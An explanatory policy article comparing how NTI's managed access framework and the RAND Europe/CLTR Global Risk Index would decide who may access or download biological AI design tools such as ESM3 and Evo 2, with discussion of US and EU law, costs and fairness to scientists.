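# How NTI, RAND and Johns Hopkins would tier the release of biological design tools

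## Biological AI tools and the choice of how to release them

A biological AI tool is an AI model that learns from biological data, such as protein sequences or whole genomes, and returns predictions or designs. Researchers use these tools to predict protein shapes, estimate which genetic changes matter, and propose molecules that might become medicines. A tool that proposes new sequences or structures is a biological design tool. Some of the abilities that serve medicine could also help someone cause harm, so developers have to decide who gets a tool and in what form.

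Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold up, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. According to Harvard's Belfer Center (2026), it learned from the structures of roughly 150,000 proteins and can predict those of hundreds of millions. A botanist with an unstudied enzyme from a crop plant can use it to get a plausible structure without first spending months in the laboratory. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, can design new proteins. The user supplies the known parts of a protein, and the model fills in the rest. Its makers used it to produce esmGFP, a new relative of the glowing protein that biologists attach to cells to track them.

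Genome models do similar work with DNA. The largest version of Evo 2, one of these models, was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence. A geneticist who finds one altered letter in a patient's gene can use Evo 2 to estimate whether the change is likely to stop the gene from working. Evo 2 can also generate new DNA sequences, which makes it a design tool as well as a predictor.

### Code, training data and weights

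A finished model has three separable parts, so "releasing" it can mean several things. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which sets out NTI's proposal, discusses each part in turn.

The code holds the architecture and the algorithms. A reviewer who has only the code can judge what is new about the method, but cannot get useful predictions until someone trains the model. The training data are the examples from which the model learns. A competent person with the code, the data and enough computing power can build a model that performs as well as the original, so a developer who withholds only the weights is relying on the cost of training to deter copying. That cost can be small. Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding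 model, costs about US$10,000, for four weeks on eight graphics chips. For a tool of that size, publishing the code comes close to publishing the model, unless the training data are private.

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned. Anyone who has both the weights and the code can run the model on a private machine, train it further on other data, remove any safeguards the developer built in and pass it on, all without oversight.

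A full release makes all three parts public, and the developer cannot undo it, because other people will have made copies and some version will probably remain available. If biologists discover two years later that the tool can do more than its makers thought, the makers can stop distributing it but cannot recall those copies. Keeping a tool closed leaves the developer free to open it later, which is a reason to go slowly when the hazard is uncertain. But going slowly can hold back other scientists, who often need the weights to reproduce a result, review it or build on it.

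The main alternative is access through an application programming interface (API), where the model runs on the host's computers and users send in requests. Because the host keeps the weights, it can check who is asking, log requests, refuse some of them, cut off accounts, and keep the safeguards in place. Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even counting each user's queries would help to flag odd behavior. Hosting can also widen access, because users don't need the computers or skill to run the model themselves. Monitoring is the weak point, because logs help little unless the host reviews them, and Carter and Butchello describe many of the monitoring methods as underdeveloped.

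Developers also mix the two. EvolutionaryScale lets anyone download the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters (weights), and keeps the 7 billion and 98 billion versions behind an API with safety filters. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a web server. After researchers objected, it released the code for running the model and let noncommercial scientists apply for the weights. Requiring users to pass stated checks before they get a tool is called managed access. A licence can forbid those users to share what they download, but the developer then has to trust them to comply. NTI's four-level managed access framework is based on the difference between holding a model and querying one.

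### Hazard and risk

A tool's hazard is what it could contribute to harm. Its risk also depends on how likely someone is to use it for harm and succeed. Carter and Butchello likewise say that the risk of misuse depends on both the tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning what it can do that would help someone cause biological harm, and the chance that an actor would use it successfully.

A biological design tool produces only a file, and someone has to make and test the design before anyone knows whether it works. At a 2024 event covered in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, objected to the impression that AI makes it easy to produce biological weapons, a process she called "very complex, very complicated". In 2023, Moulange and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attempt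 to cause harm with a biological design tool, and they expected any misuse to come first from well-resourced, technically competent groups.

Those who worry more can accept all of this, as some simple arithmetic shows. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) treat a biological attack as a chain of seven steps and judge, subjectively as they admit, that a protein model could ease several of them. If every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. To use invented numbers, if each step had a 50% chance of success, the attack would succeed about once in 128 tries. Raising four of the steps to 75% would make that about once in 25, a fivefold increase. If one of the other steps had only a one-in-a-thousand chance, the increase would still be fivefold, but the overall chance would be tiny. Ouagrham-Gormley's point is about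 the overall chance, while Qureshi and colleagues are mostly concerned with the increase. The increase would matter much more if some other technology made the hard step easier, and at the same event Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins raised the possibility of automated and remotely operated laboratories.

A biologist can estimate a tool's hazard by examining it, but estimating its risk takes knowledge of weapons programs and the people who might start one. Carter and Butchello concede that many developers lack access to this expertise, so their fallback guidance sorts tools mainly by capability. Their "risk levels" are therefore closer to hazard levels.

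### Why rules for language models fit badly

Lawmakers wrote the first rules for advanced AI with large language models in mind, the systems behind chatbots. Those rules usually apply above some amount of training computation, because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. NTI's blog post *Risky Business* warns that such rules might miss specialized biological design tools, which can be much cheaper to train. Moulange and colleagues compared a reported US$63 million to train GPT-4, then the strongest language model, with US$10,000 for RoseTTAFold. Biological models have grown since, but a computing threshold that covers only the largest language models still misses them.

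Biological AI tools also come from university groups and start-ups in many countries, whereas only a few companies can train a leading language model, and a regulator can easily list them. The groups building biological tools often have no security staff and no lawyer to read a new regulation. Rules that a large company can treat as a routine expense could stop a small laboratory from publishing.

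The field also has a strong habit of open publication, for good scientific reasons. Most chatbot safeguards depend on the company hosting the chatbot, and they have no counterpart once biologists have downloaded a model's weights. The Belfer Center cites a review by the research group Epoch AI of about 370 biological foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks). Fewer than 3 percent of the accompanying publications documented any safeguard, such as a safety evaluation, an access control or the exclusion of some training data. Many of the models may need no safeguard, and a developer can take a precaution without writing it up, but the figure still suggests that most authors do not treat safeguards as part of publishing a model.

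In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025), Melissa Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that language models might let more people attempt an attack, whereas some biological models could make an attack or a laboratory accident much worse, which she calls raising the ceiling of harm. In a talk, *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*, she pointed out that testing a biological model for dangerous abilities can itself generate dangerous information, and she suggested that assessment may have to come earlier in a model's life.

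### The three organizations

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a Washington nonprofit that originally focused on nuclear weapons and now also has a biosecurity program. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder, paid for NTI's 2026 framework. To write it, Carter, a consultant, and Butchello, an NTI program officer, interviewed developers and funders who had tried or considered managed access, then 15 other people, and took comments on a full draft at a workshop in September 2025. Their advice is for people who fund, build and host biological AI tools, so they propose practices that a laboratory could adopt without new legislation.

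RAND is a nonprofit research organization that has long worked for the US government. Its work on AI and biology is done in a division that studies large-scale threats and aims its analysis at "decisionmakers". RAND lists Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn among the division's philanthropic supporters. In RAND's podcast episode *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, a biologist on the team, described her earlier job at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, where she built up the government's capacity to evaluate AI models for security weaknesses. RAND Europe wrote the Global Risk Index with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

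The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is part of the university's school of public health and focuses on epidemics and other threats to health. Its audience is mainly government officials. The work listed on its *AIxBio* page includes responses to federal agencies, comments to a congressional commission on biotechnology and testimony from December 2025. The Center names no funder there.

Hopkins researchers released a preprint in June 2024 on which biological capabilities evaluators should test for first, and a paper in May 2025 on capabilities of concern. The Global Risk Index came out in September 2025 and NTI's framework in January 2026. In February 2026 Hopkins researchers and colleagues elsewhere published a scheme of graded controls on biological data in *Science*. Carter and Butchello adapted the list of misuse scenarios in NTI's framework from the Global Risk Index, whose lead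 author, Toby Webster, commented on the framework. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Binding law in late 2026

The United States came closest to a rule for these models in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required developers to tell the government about any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Developers could still decide how to release their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

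Nothing equivalent has replaced it. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI set up a voluntary review that covers only cybersecurity. California and New York have passed binding safety laws, but both start at 10^26 operations. California's heavier duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The newest federal biosecurity policies don't govern the release decision either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated 16 November). The July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work, including model development, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. The November policy on DNA synthesis requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers who screen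 their orders. Its duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on developers of design tools.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it is unclear whether it covers biological design tools. Its duties to assess and reduce biological risk fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so a model must first count as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The main question is therefore whether protein sequences count as language. Hopkins argues that the Commission could declare that they do, or could use a separate clause for models that "exceptionally" show wide-ranging ability. Qureshi and colleagues are less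 hopeful, because the guidelines link language to communication and reasoning and exclude models of "physical systems". They conclude that ESM3 is not meaningfully regulated. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Computation would be a poor test even if the language question were decided the other way. Qureshi and colleagues attribute about 10^24 operations to the smallest ESM3, while Hopkins attributes that figure to the largest. Hopkins is probably right. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. With the 771 billion units reported for ESM3, the largest version would have taken about 4.5 × 10^23 operations and the smallest under 10^22. On this estimate, the largest version, which is already restricted to an API, exceeds the European threshold, while the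 smallest, which anyone can download, falls below it.

The Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would create an advisory group to monitor biological models and raise alerts about them. The act is still a draft.

The evidence for the United Kingdom is thinner. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) found no enforceable trigger for AI-generated protein designs in four British policy instruments, but it was a quick hackathon study without legal review. The government has since announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. *Great Britain*, the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the announcement, describes the lab as an independent nonprofit that will develop ways to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines and treatments. The lab has no stated power over how anyone releases a model.

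## NTI's managed access framework

No law clearly settles who may have access to a new biological AI tool, so the laboratory that trained it usually decides. Until recently, laboratories could find little written advice on this decision. In an earlier NTI paper, *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) proposed a written framework for managed access as one of several pilot projects. They expected built-in safeguards to depend on managed access, because users of a fully released tool can remove its safeguards.

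Carter and Butchello set out the framework in January 2026. They separate three questions that debates about open release often conflate: how hazardous a tool is, whether users hold a copy or can only query one, and what users must show about themselves before getting access. They expect the guidance on each to change with experience, but the structure to stay the same. They want tighter access to riskier tools, but they also want scientists anywhere with a legitimate use for a tool to be able to get it. Many of the framework's details reflect concern for those scientists.

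### Four levels and two forms of access

Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels, from very low to high. For each level they specify who may have the full model and who may use it through an API.

| Risk level | Full release (code, training data and weights) | API access, with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
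| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

From level 2 up, NTI's framework requires the same checks for API access to a tool as for full release of a tool one level lower. Full release requires no check at level 1, and the checks become one step stricter with each level, so API access requires no check at levels 1 and 2. A virologist who wants to query a level 4 tool on its developer's server goes through the same checks as one who wants to download a level 3 tool. Only someone who wants a private copy of a level 4 tool has to document a specific project.

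The one-level reduction for hosted tools is reasonable in outline, because the host keeps control of the tool. Carter and Butchello do not try to show that hosting lowers the risk by one level, and they could hardly do so because the levels have no unit of measurement. The reduction is a convenient convention, and it makes sense only if the host provides what they call "appropriate oversight". They do not specify what that involves, since it should vary with the tool, its level and its number of users. Their options extend to software agents that look for worrying patterns, and a few participants raised the idea of a link to law enforcement. The framework does not prevent a host that collects logs but never reads them from using the lighter checks.

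Another difficulty with Level 2 is that anyone may use the hosted tool without giving a name, so a host who notices an unusual series of requests can refuse them but may not know whom to ask about them. Carter and Butchello suggest that hosts could verify heavy users more closely, which would help in some of these cases.

The two columns also simplify a longer range of access options. In 2024 Carter and colleagues described a spectrum that ran from code, data and weights, through packaged programs and two kinds of API, to use only on the developer's premises. One kind of API lets users fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data. Carter and Butchello count this as API access and advise hosts to monitor the fine-tuning. But a fine-tuned model may do things the original could not, so its users may be working with a tool whose level nobody has assessed.

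The table allows some access at every level. Even at level 4, a scientist with a suitable project can have the code, data and weights, because Carter and Butchello want other scientists to be able to review and check even the most hazardous tools. For levels 3 and 4, they also mention an intermediate option in which users work with the weights on a protected system that blocks all downloads.

### How a tool gets its level

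For developers who cannot get a full risk assessment from experts, Carter and Butchello offer a list of misuse scenarios, three aggravating factors and an example for each level.

The list, adapted from the Global Risk Index, has 19 scenarios covering eight types of tool: those that design viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells), engineer proteins, design small molecules, modify or design genomes, predict the properties of pathogens, model how pathogens interact with their hosts, model the immune system or design vaccines, and plan or automate experiments. The scenarios are general, such as someone using a protein tool to make a toxin more harmful or an automation tool to produce a biological agent on a larger scale. Vaccine tools are included because insight into an emerging virus can help someone design a harmful variant as well as a vaccine. The developer has to judge how much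 the tool could contribute to any of the scenarios.

A tool may belong at a higher level if one or more of the aggravating factors applies:

- **New experimental data.** Good data on pathogens are scarce, so a model that has learned from measurements nobody else has may have abilities that no other model has. The concern grows if its makers produced the data on a large scale or in repeated rounds of testing and retraining.
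- **Novel designs.** The tool can propose working molecules very unlike those in nature. Laboratory proof that such designs work may raise the level further.
- **Generality.** The tool can make predictions or designs across many kinds of organism.

The same features make a model scientifically interesting, so the best new tools will tend to have them.

Carter and Butchello's example for level 1 is a model that uses protein sequences and structures to predict whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules. Their level 2 example is a general foundation model trained on a very large number of protein or genome sequences. It works across many domains of life but has not been validated in a laboratory. The level 3 model is trained on genomes of adeno-associated virus, a common carrier for gene therapy, and designs variants that can evade existing immunity. It is unlikely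 to work for other viruses. The level 4 model is trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and has been validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do.

Developers choose a level by reading the scenarios, factors and examples, with no score or cut-off to separate the levels. The examples do not settle how to weigh one consideration against another. Generality is an aggravating factor, yet the general foundation model is at level 2, below the narrow gene-therapy model at level 3. Presumably Carter and Butchello put more weight on what the narrow model does, since getting past immunity is close to some of the listed scenarios, but they do not explain the choice. They also do not specify how much generality would raise an untested foundation model to level 3. Two careful developers could therefore disagree, and Carter and Butchello report no trial in which people independently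 assigned levels to the same tools.

Under NTI's framework, laboratory tests may raise a model's level even though its weights have not changed. Suppose a university group makes 50 proteins that the level 2 model designed and finds that 20 of them work. The model no longer matches the level 2 example and may now warrant a higher level. It is reasonable for levels to respond to evidence, but a developer who skips the tests can keep the lower level, and the tests may come only after a full release. Carter and Butchello advise developers to think about risk before training begins, so that they can plan for an API if they will need one. At that stage, however, developers can only guess how well the designs will work.

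### What users have to show

Carter and Butchello modeled the user checks on those used by companies that make DNA to order. These companies check both the customer and the sequence, and they ask more questions when the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or a toxin. Carter has written or co-written several papers on customer screening.

Level 1, full release, requires no checks, and each later level adds to the checks before it. At level 2, the developer automatically confirms the user's email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in biological AI tools. Evidence can be an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. If the organization is unfamiliar, the developer might look for its website. Many scientists already go through a similar check to use GISAID, a database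 of influenza and other virus genomes, which requires registration with an institutional email address.

Level 3 adds stronger proof of identity, for example a video call or a government-issued document. The developer also looks for signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference attendance or a job at a relevant company. Users would complete training on safeguarding the tools against misuse, where such training exists. At level 4, the developer also checks the project, using grant documents, evidence of institutional oversight or a conversation with someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

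Level 3 users are supposed to have "a reason to access the tool", but the checks at that level mostly establish who they are and whether they work in science. The closest thing to a check on reasons is a "reasonable explanation", which a developer can accept when the other evidence of scientific standing gives no assurance. Only level 4 includes a review of what the user plans to do.

DNA companies go further with their riskiest orders and often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello require no checks at level 1 because a biological AI tool gives its user no physical material. This is presumably also why their checks at higher levels are lighter than the DNA companies'. They acknowledge that a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight than they describe.

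In another respect, the comparison with DNA companies supports stricter checks on users who receive model weights. A DNA company sees each sequence before shipping, so it can reconsider a customer with every order. A developer who releases weights can check the user only once and can't see what the user later does with the model. A developer who offers the model through an API is in a position much closer to the DNA company's, which may be the best argument for lighter checks on API users.

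### Licences and passing a tool on

A developer who hands over a full model also has to decide whether the recipient may share it. For level 1, Carter and Butchello think an ordinary open-source licence may be enough, such as the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute software as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. At level 2, the licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, it should forbid sharing, and developers could ask for a signature instead of a click on a web page. If a tool has built-in safeguards, the licence could also require users to leave them in place.

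The level 2 term requires anyone who shares the model to carry out the developer's checks. A postdoc who sends the model to a friend at another university should first confirm that the friend qualifies, and the friend then takes on the same duty. The term also seems to rule out posting a copy on a public website. Carter and Butchello do not say how a developer would find out about a breach, and they note that nobody has produced standard licences for biological AI tools. One small foundation in their case studies spent a good deal of time and money on lawyers to work out its own arrangements.

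### Open foundation models at level 2

Only level 1 tools can be fully released to anyone. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels, so much of the framework's practical effect would come from level 2. Their example of a level 2 tool is a general foundation model for proteins or genomes, which developers often let people download freely. They mention the open version of ESM3 but don't assign a level to it or to any other named tool.

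If a developer judged a new model of this kind to be level 2, a user with a university email address would fill in a form before downloading it. A hobbyist with no affiliation might not get the weights but could still query the model, without giving a name, if the developer hosted it. This is a small burden on users but a larger change for developers, who could no longer post the weights on a public page.

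Publication may also be a problem, because most scientific journals and many funders require authors to make their data and tools openly available. Several people in the case studies had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back. But a journal can agree to less than full release. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science arranged tiered access to data and tools from a study that *Science* published in 2025.

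NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (May 2026) found that open-source work remains active, while some companies keep their latest models private. In December 2025, the University of Washington released the protein design tool RFdiffusion3 as open-source software. A growing number of companies sell design services through web pages or APIs, which NTI counts as new examples of managed access because customers can use the tool without seeing the weights. The companies have commercial reasons to keep their weights private, which university laboratories mostly lack.

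### The interviews, and who assigns the level

Two of Carter and Butchello's six case studies came from US national laboratories. The others came from an international vaccine collaboration, a small foundation that shares datasets, a funder that also develops tools, and a small international organization with sensitive material from a study of DNA screening. More than 30 people contributed, counting the later interviews and the workshop. Four were from RAND or RAND Europe and two were from Johns Hopkins, but Carter and Butchello alone are responsible for the text.

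The case studies are good evidence that developers lack guidance. One national laboratory had to arrange its own consultation with biosecurity experts because there was no established method for judging its tools. The other national laboratory had an easier time with a detailed epidemic model, but only because its government sponsor told it to restrict access. The case studies are weaker evidence that the framework would work, because none of the six organizations was an ordinary university laboratory, although university scientists contributed later, and some of the access controls had little to do with biosecurity. For example, the foundation restricted its datasets mainly to give the scientists who made them time to publish.

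Developers assign the levels to their own tools. Carter and Butchello urge them to work with biosecurity experts, but no outside body has to confirm the result, so in practice developers may assess their tools alone. They also benefit from a lower level, which brings more users and makes publication easier.

### The objection from cost

Managed access requires staff time to check users, computing power to host tools and lawyers to handle licences. Many interviewees thought a simple registration page at level 2 would reduce risk without much burden on users. Carter and Butchello concede that some developers would struggle to maintain even that, especially at institutions with little money or high staff turnover. At levels 3 and 4, staff must also make calls and read documents. As a hypothetical example, if each level 3 check took half an hour and 400 people a year requested the tool, the checks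 would take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

An API involves lighter checks but a larger computing bill, which grows as more people use the tool. According to Carter and colleagues' 2024 paper, academic laboratories generally get little or no money to maintain finished projects. University laboratories, which have the least money for hosting, therefore also have a practical reason to prefer full release, since the tool stays available after the grant has ended and its developers have moved on.

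Carter and Butchello propose that funders pay for managed access by offering cheap or free hosting to developers who manage access properly, and by supporting shared platforms that could check users on behalf of many laboratories. Some platforms already check their users. But interviewees warned that a platform would be expensive to set up and maintain, and Carter and Butchello do not estimate the cost. The framework is voluntary, so a laboratory whose funder does not pay has little reason to follow it beyond its own sense of responsibility.

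In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a largely admiring response to the framework, a University of Virginia academic expects that most promotion and tenure committees would not see a managed access release as a contribution comparable to open-source software. The author sits on such committees, which took years to start giving credit for open-source software. Free hosting would not change that view. Carter and Butchello ask funders and governments to create incentives for adoption, but only as use of the framework becomes more common, and it may not become common without those incentives.

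### The objection from fairness

The checks can also shut out people with good reasons to use a tool. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favor established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a new institute may be doing useful work on a local disease without a recognizable email address, many publications or a large grant.

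Carter and Butchello respond mainly by making their suggested checks flexible, so that a user without a credential can give a reasonable explanation instead. One interviewee wanted a person to review the evidence instead of leaving the decision to an automated check, and another participant wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Carter and Butchello also count on APIs to reach more people.

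Flexibility slows review, since a person who weighs explanations one by one takes much longer than a program that checks email addresses. It also fits awkwardly with Carter and Butchello's demand for transparent and consistently applied criteria, because a reviewer who has never heard of two small institutes may accept an explanation from one and reject a similar explanation from the other.

Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One interviewee said researchers could fear that their interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Others thought a platform run by the US government might put off foreign users. Among the case studies, the US national laboratories were the most confident that they could handle the computing, the legal work and the vetting. The hosts best able to vet users may therefore be among those that foreign scientists trust least.

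### NTI's follow-up in 2026

When NTI announced the framework, it said it would work with others on clear risk tiers and explore the possibility of building a demonstration platform. A month later Jaime Yassif, a senior adviser to its biosecurity program, said more firmly that NTI would next establish "a clearly defined set of risk tiers" and work with partners to develop the platform. Her wording suggests that NTI did not think the January levels were clearly defined yet. NTI does not appear to have published the tiers or opened the platform since.

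Experts whom NTI consulted for its May scan complained that the field has focused on testing models without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, so nobody can turn the test results into policy. Four levels without boundaries have the same weakness, because a developer with a detailed test result still would not know which level applies. NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organization based in Beijing, have set up an international working group to improve tests of biological capabilities. Better tests would help, but the boundaries between levels would still have to be set.

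Managed access has also had problems outside biology. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted a language model with strong hacking abilities to vetted cybersecurity partners. NTI noted that reports of unauthorized access appeared within days, and took this as a sign that such controls are hard to maintain. RAND (2026) still included managed access among nine overlapping safeguards in August. The reports suggest that a level 4 developer should worry about stolen access as well as about who applies for it.

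A fuller trial may come from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development and took part in NTI's project. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes plans for an AI system that would help with vaccine work from detecting a pathogen to regulatory approval. Users who want its riskier data or tools would face stricter verification. The tension over fairness has come up there too. CEPI wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance, while participants at its March 2026 workshop in Nairobi wanted judgments about trusted users to depend on context.

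Technical development of the system has only just begun. Unlike most developers, CEPI has RAND's help in identifying misuse scenarios and a philanthropic partner, Sentinel Bio, for its biosecurity work. Users who need the full range of data and tools will have legal agreements with CEPI or its partners. Even if tiered access works for CEPI, a university group with one model and no legal department could find it too hard to run.

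## The Global Risk Index from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Carter and Butchello adapted their misuse scenarios from the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which Toby Webster and five colleagues published in September 2025 for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. NTI wrote its framework for developers deciding who gets a new tool, whereas Webster and colleagues examined existing tools to work out which most needed a closer look.

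Zakaria (2026), a co-author of the index at RAND Europe, described how it was made in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a talk at a webinar run by the Asia Centre for Health Security. The steps were to define categories of tool, search for tools, shortlist them, survey the landscape, assess the tools that remained, and combine the assessments into a composite score. Zakaria said the index was meant to give a current picture of the most advanced tools and to use a method structured enough to repeat.

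### From 1,131 tools to 57

Webster and colleagues sorted tools by task into the same eight types that Carter and Butchello's scenarios cover, from viral vector design to the automation of experiments. Scientists usually describe their tools by task, so these categories make searching easier, but they suit general models less well. For example, a genome model that estimates the effects of mutations and also writes new sequences belongs in at least two categories. Zakaria acknowledged that the boundaries between specialized tools, biology foundation models and general AI are blurring, and that rigid categories miss risks at the edges.

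The search found 1,131 different tools from 76 countries. Of these, 890 came from the published literature, 196 from expert suggestions, and 45 from a targeted search. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, gives the total as 1,107.) Because almost four in five came from the literature, the list is probably weakest on tools that companies use privately and never write up, which would be included only if one of the experts happened to know of them.

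All eight categories were growing fast. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, reprinted the chart of this growth. It suggested that as tools spread and parts of research become automated, more people may gain the specialized knowledge whose scarcity has held back weapons development. A count of tools is weak support for that, since it counts a minor prediction program and a leading genome model equally.

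Webster and colleagues allowed for this by shortlisting only tools that might be at the frontier of what such tools can do. That left 367, about a third of the list. From these they picked a "minimal set" of 57 for full assessment, an average of about seven per category. More than half of the 57 had appeared within the previous 18 months.

Webster and colleagues chose the 57 tools to cover different tasks within each category, different types and architectures of tool, and different misuse-relevant capabilities, rather than simply taking the most capable tools on the shortlist. This is a sensible way to survey the kinds of hazard, but it makes the results hard to generalize. If six shortlisted tools did nearly the same thing equally well, assessors who wanted variety would rate one or two and leave the others unrated, even though they were just as hazardous. Because 310 shortlisted tools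 have no rating, more tools probably deserve the top rating than received it.

The index's percentages don't apply to all 1,131 tools. The assessors put 23% of the 57 tools they assessed in the top band. The same share of 1,131 would be about 260, but the true number is very likely much lower because most of the 1,131 had shown no sign of frontier capability.

### How a tool gets its color

Webster and colleagues recorded when and where developers had released the tools, and mapped each tool onto a "risk chain", the series of steps that lead to harm. They then rated the 57 tools on two criteria.

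One of the index's ratings is for misuse-relevant capabilities. Several tools in the highest band can predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes the planned, continuously updated successor to the index.

The other rating is for maturity and availability. Maturity usually means how far a technology has progressed from first demonstration to dependable use, and availability means how easily an outsider can get it. A documented program that anyone can download should therefore rate higher than a prototype that only its developers can run, even if both can do the same things.

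The composite score combines the ratings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the top group had high misuse potential "due to dangerous capabilities and accessibility", so easy access worsened the score. Zakaria presented the composite without its scales or cut-offs, and RAND's summary gives only the resulting colors.

| Color | Tools | Share of the 57 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
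| Red | 13 | 23% | Recommended action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action |
| Green | 29 | 51% | No immediate action required |

The 57 tools came from 24 countries, so no single government could deal with all of them. Manlangit and colleagues report that protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that 47 of the 57 tools (82.5%) had at least one open-source component. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, a share that would have changed by almost eight percentage points if one tool had been classified differently.

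### What a color triggers

Webster and colleagues recommend action on tools rated Red and case-by-case follow-up on tools rated Amber. Neither rating comes with an access tier, and nobody has to respond to either.

Zakaria's most urgent recommendation was to assess the priority tools in greater depth, through evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do) and red-teaming (having people probe a model for harmful results). She also recommended investment in technical safeguards and oversight, periodic reassessment and better international coordination. A developer with a Red tool would learn from this that other people ought to test it, but not whether to take down the download page in the meantime or which users should keep access. Under NTI's framework, by contrast, a developer who places a tool at level 4 knows which checks to carry out before handing it over.

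Zakaria listed cost-benefit analysis among the improvements for future assessments, along with threat modeling, which means working out who might misuse a tool and how. The colors therefore seem to leave out how much good a tool does. That is reasonable if the aim is to decide what to test, because a test does not take the tool away from anyone. But restricting access can take a tool away from people who benefit from it, so two Red tools could deserve different treatment if hospitals relied on one and hardly anyone used the other.

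### What happens when availability counts

The composite is also hard to use as a release rule because it depends partly on how the developer has already released the tool. On a hypothetical scale, assessors could rate capability from 1 to 4, rate maturity and availability together from 1 to 4, and add the two scores. A total of 4 or 5 would be Amber, and 6 or more would be Red. A tool with a capability score of 4 would then move from Amber to Red if wider release raised its other score from 1 to 2.

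| Invented tool | Capability | Maturity and availability | Total | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, free to download | 3 | 4 | 7 | Red |
| B, hosted behind an API | 3 | 2 | 5 | Amber |
| C, kept inside one laboratory | 4 | 1 | 5 | Amber |
| D, free to download | 2 | 4 | 6 | Red |

Tools A and B have equally hazardous capabilities, but A is Red because anyone can get it. B is Amber partly because access to it is restricted. Its developer might see the Amber rating and conclude that it would be safe to publish the weights, but publishing them would raise the second rating to 4 and the total to 7, making B Red too.

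Tool D outranks tool C although it is less capable. This could also happen in the real index, depending on the rule it uses to combine ratings. Assessors could prevent it by reserving Red for tools with a high capability rating, as is common in risk matrices. The gap between A and B is harder to remove because it can arise under any rule that lets availability change a tool's color.

A developer deciding whether to release a tool would do better to look at the capability rating alone, or to ask what color the tool would have once it was public. An assessor might also wrongly lower A's availability rating if its makers closed the download page, since people who already had copies could go on using and sharing them.

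Counting availability makes more sense for a testing queue. A team that can examine ten tools a year has good reason to begin with those anyone can run today, since a hosted tool has an operator who could notice misuse and stop it. There is also a case for testing closed tools first, because the results can still affect whether their developers release them. Once thousands of copies of a tool are in circulation, results come too late for that, although vaccine makers and DNA companies can use them to decide what to prepare for. Someone worried mainly about misuse in the coming year should probably follow the index's order, while a funder with several unreleased tools in its portfolio should start with the most capable.

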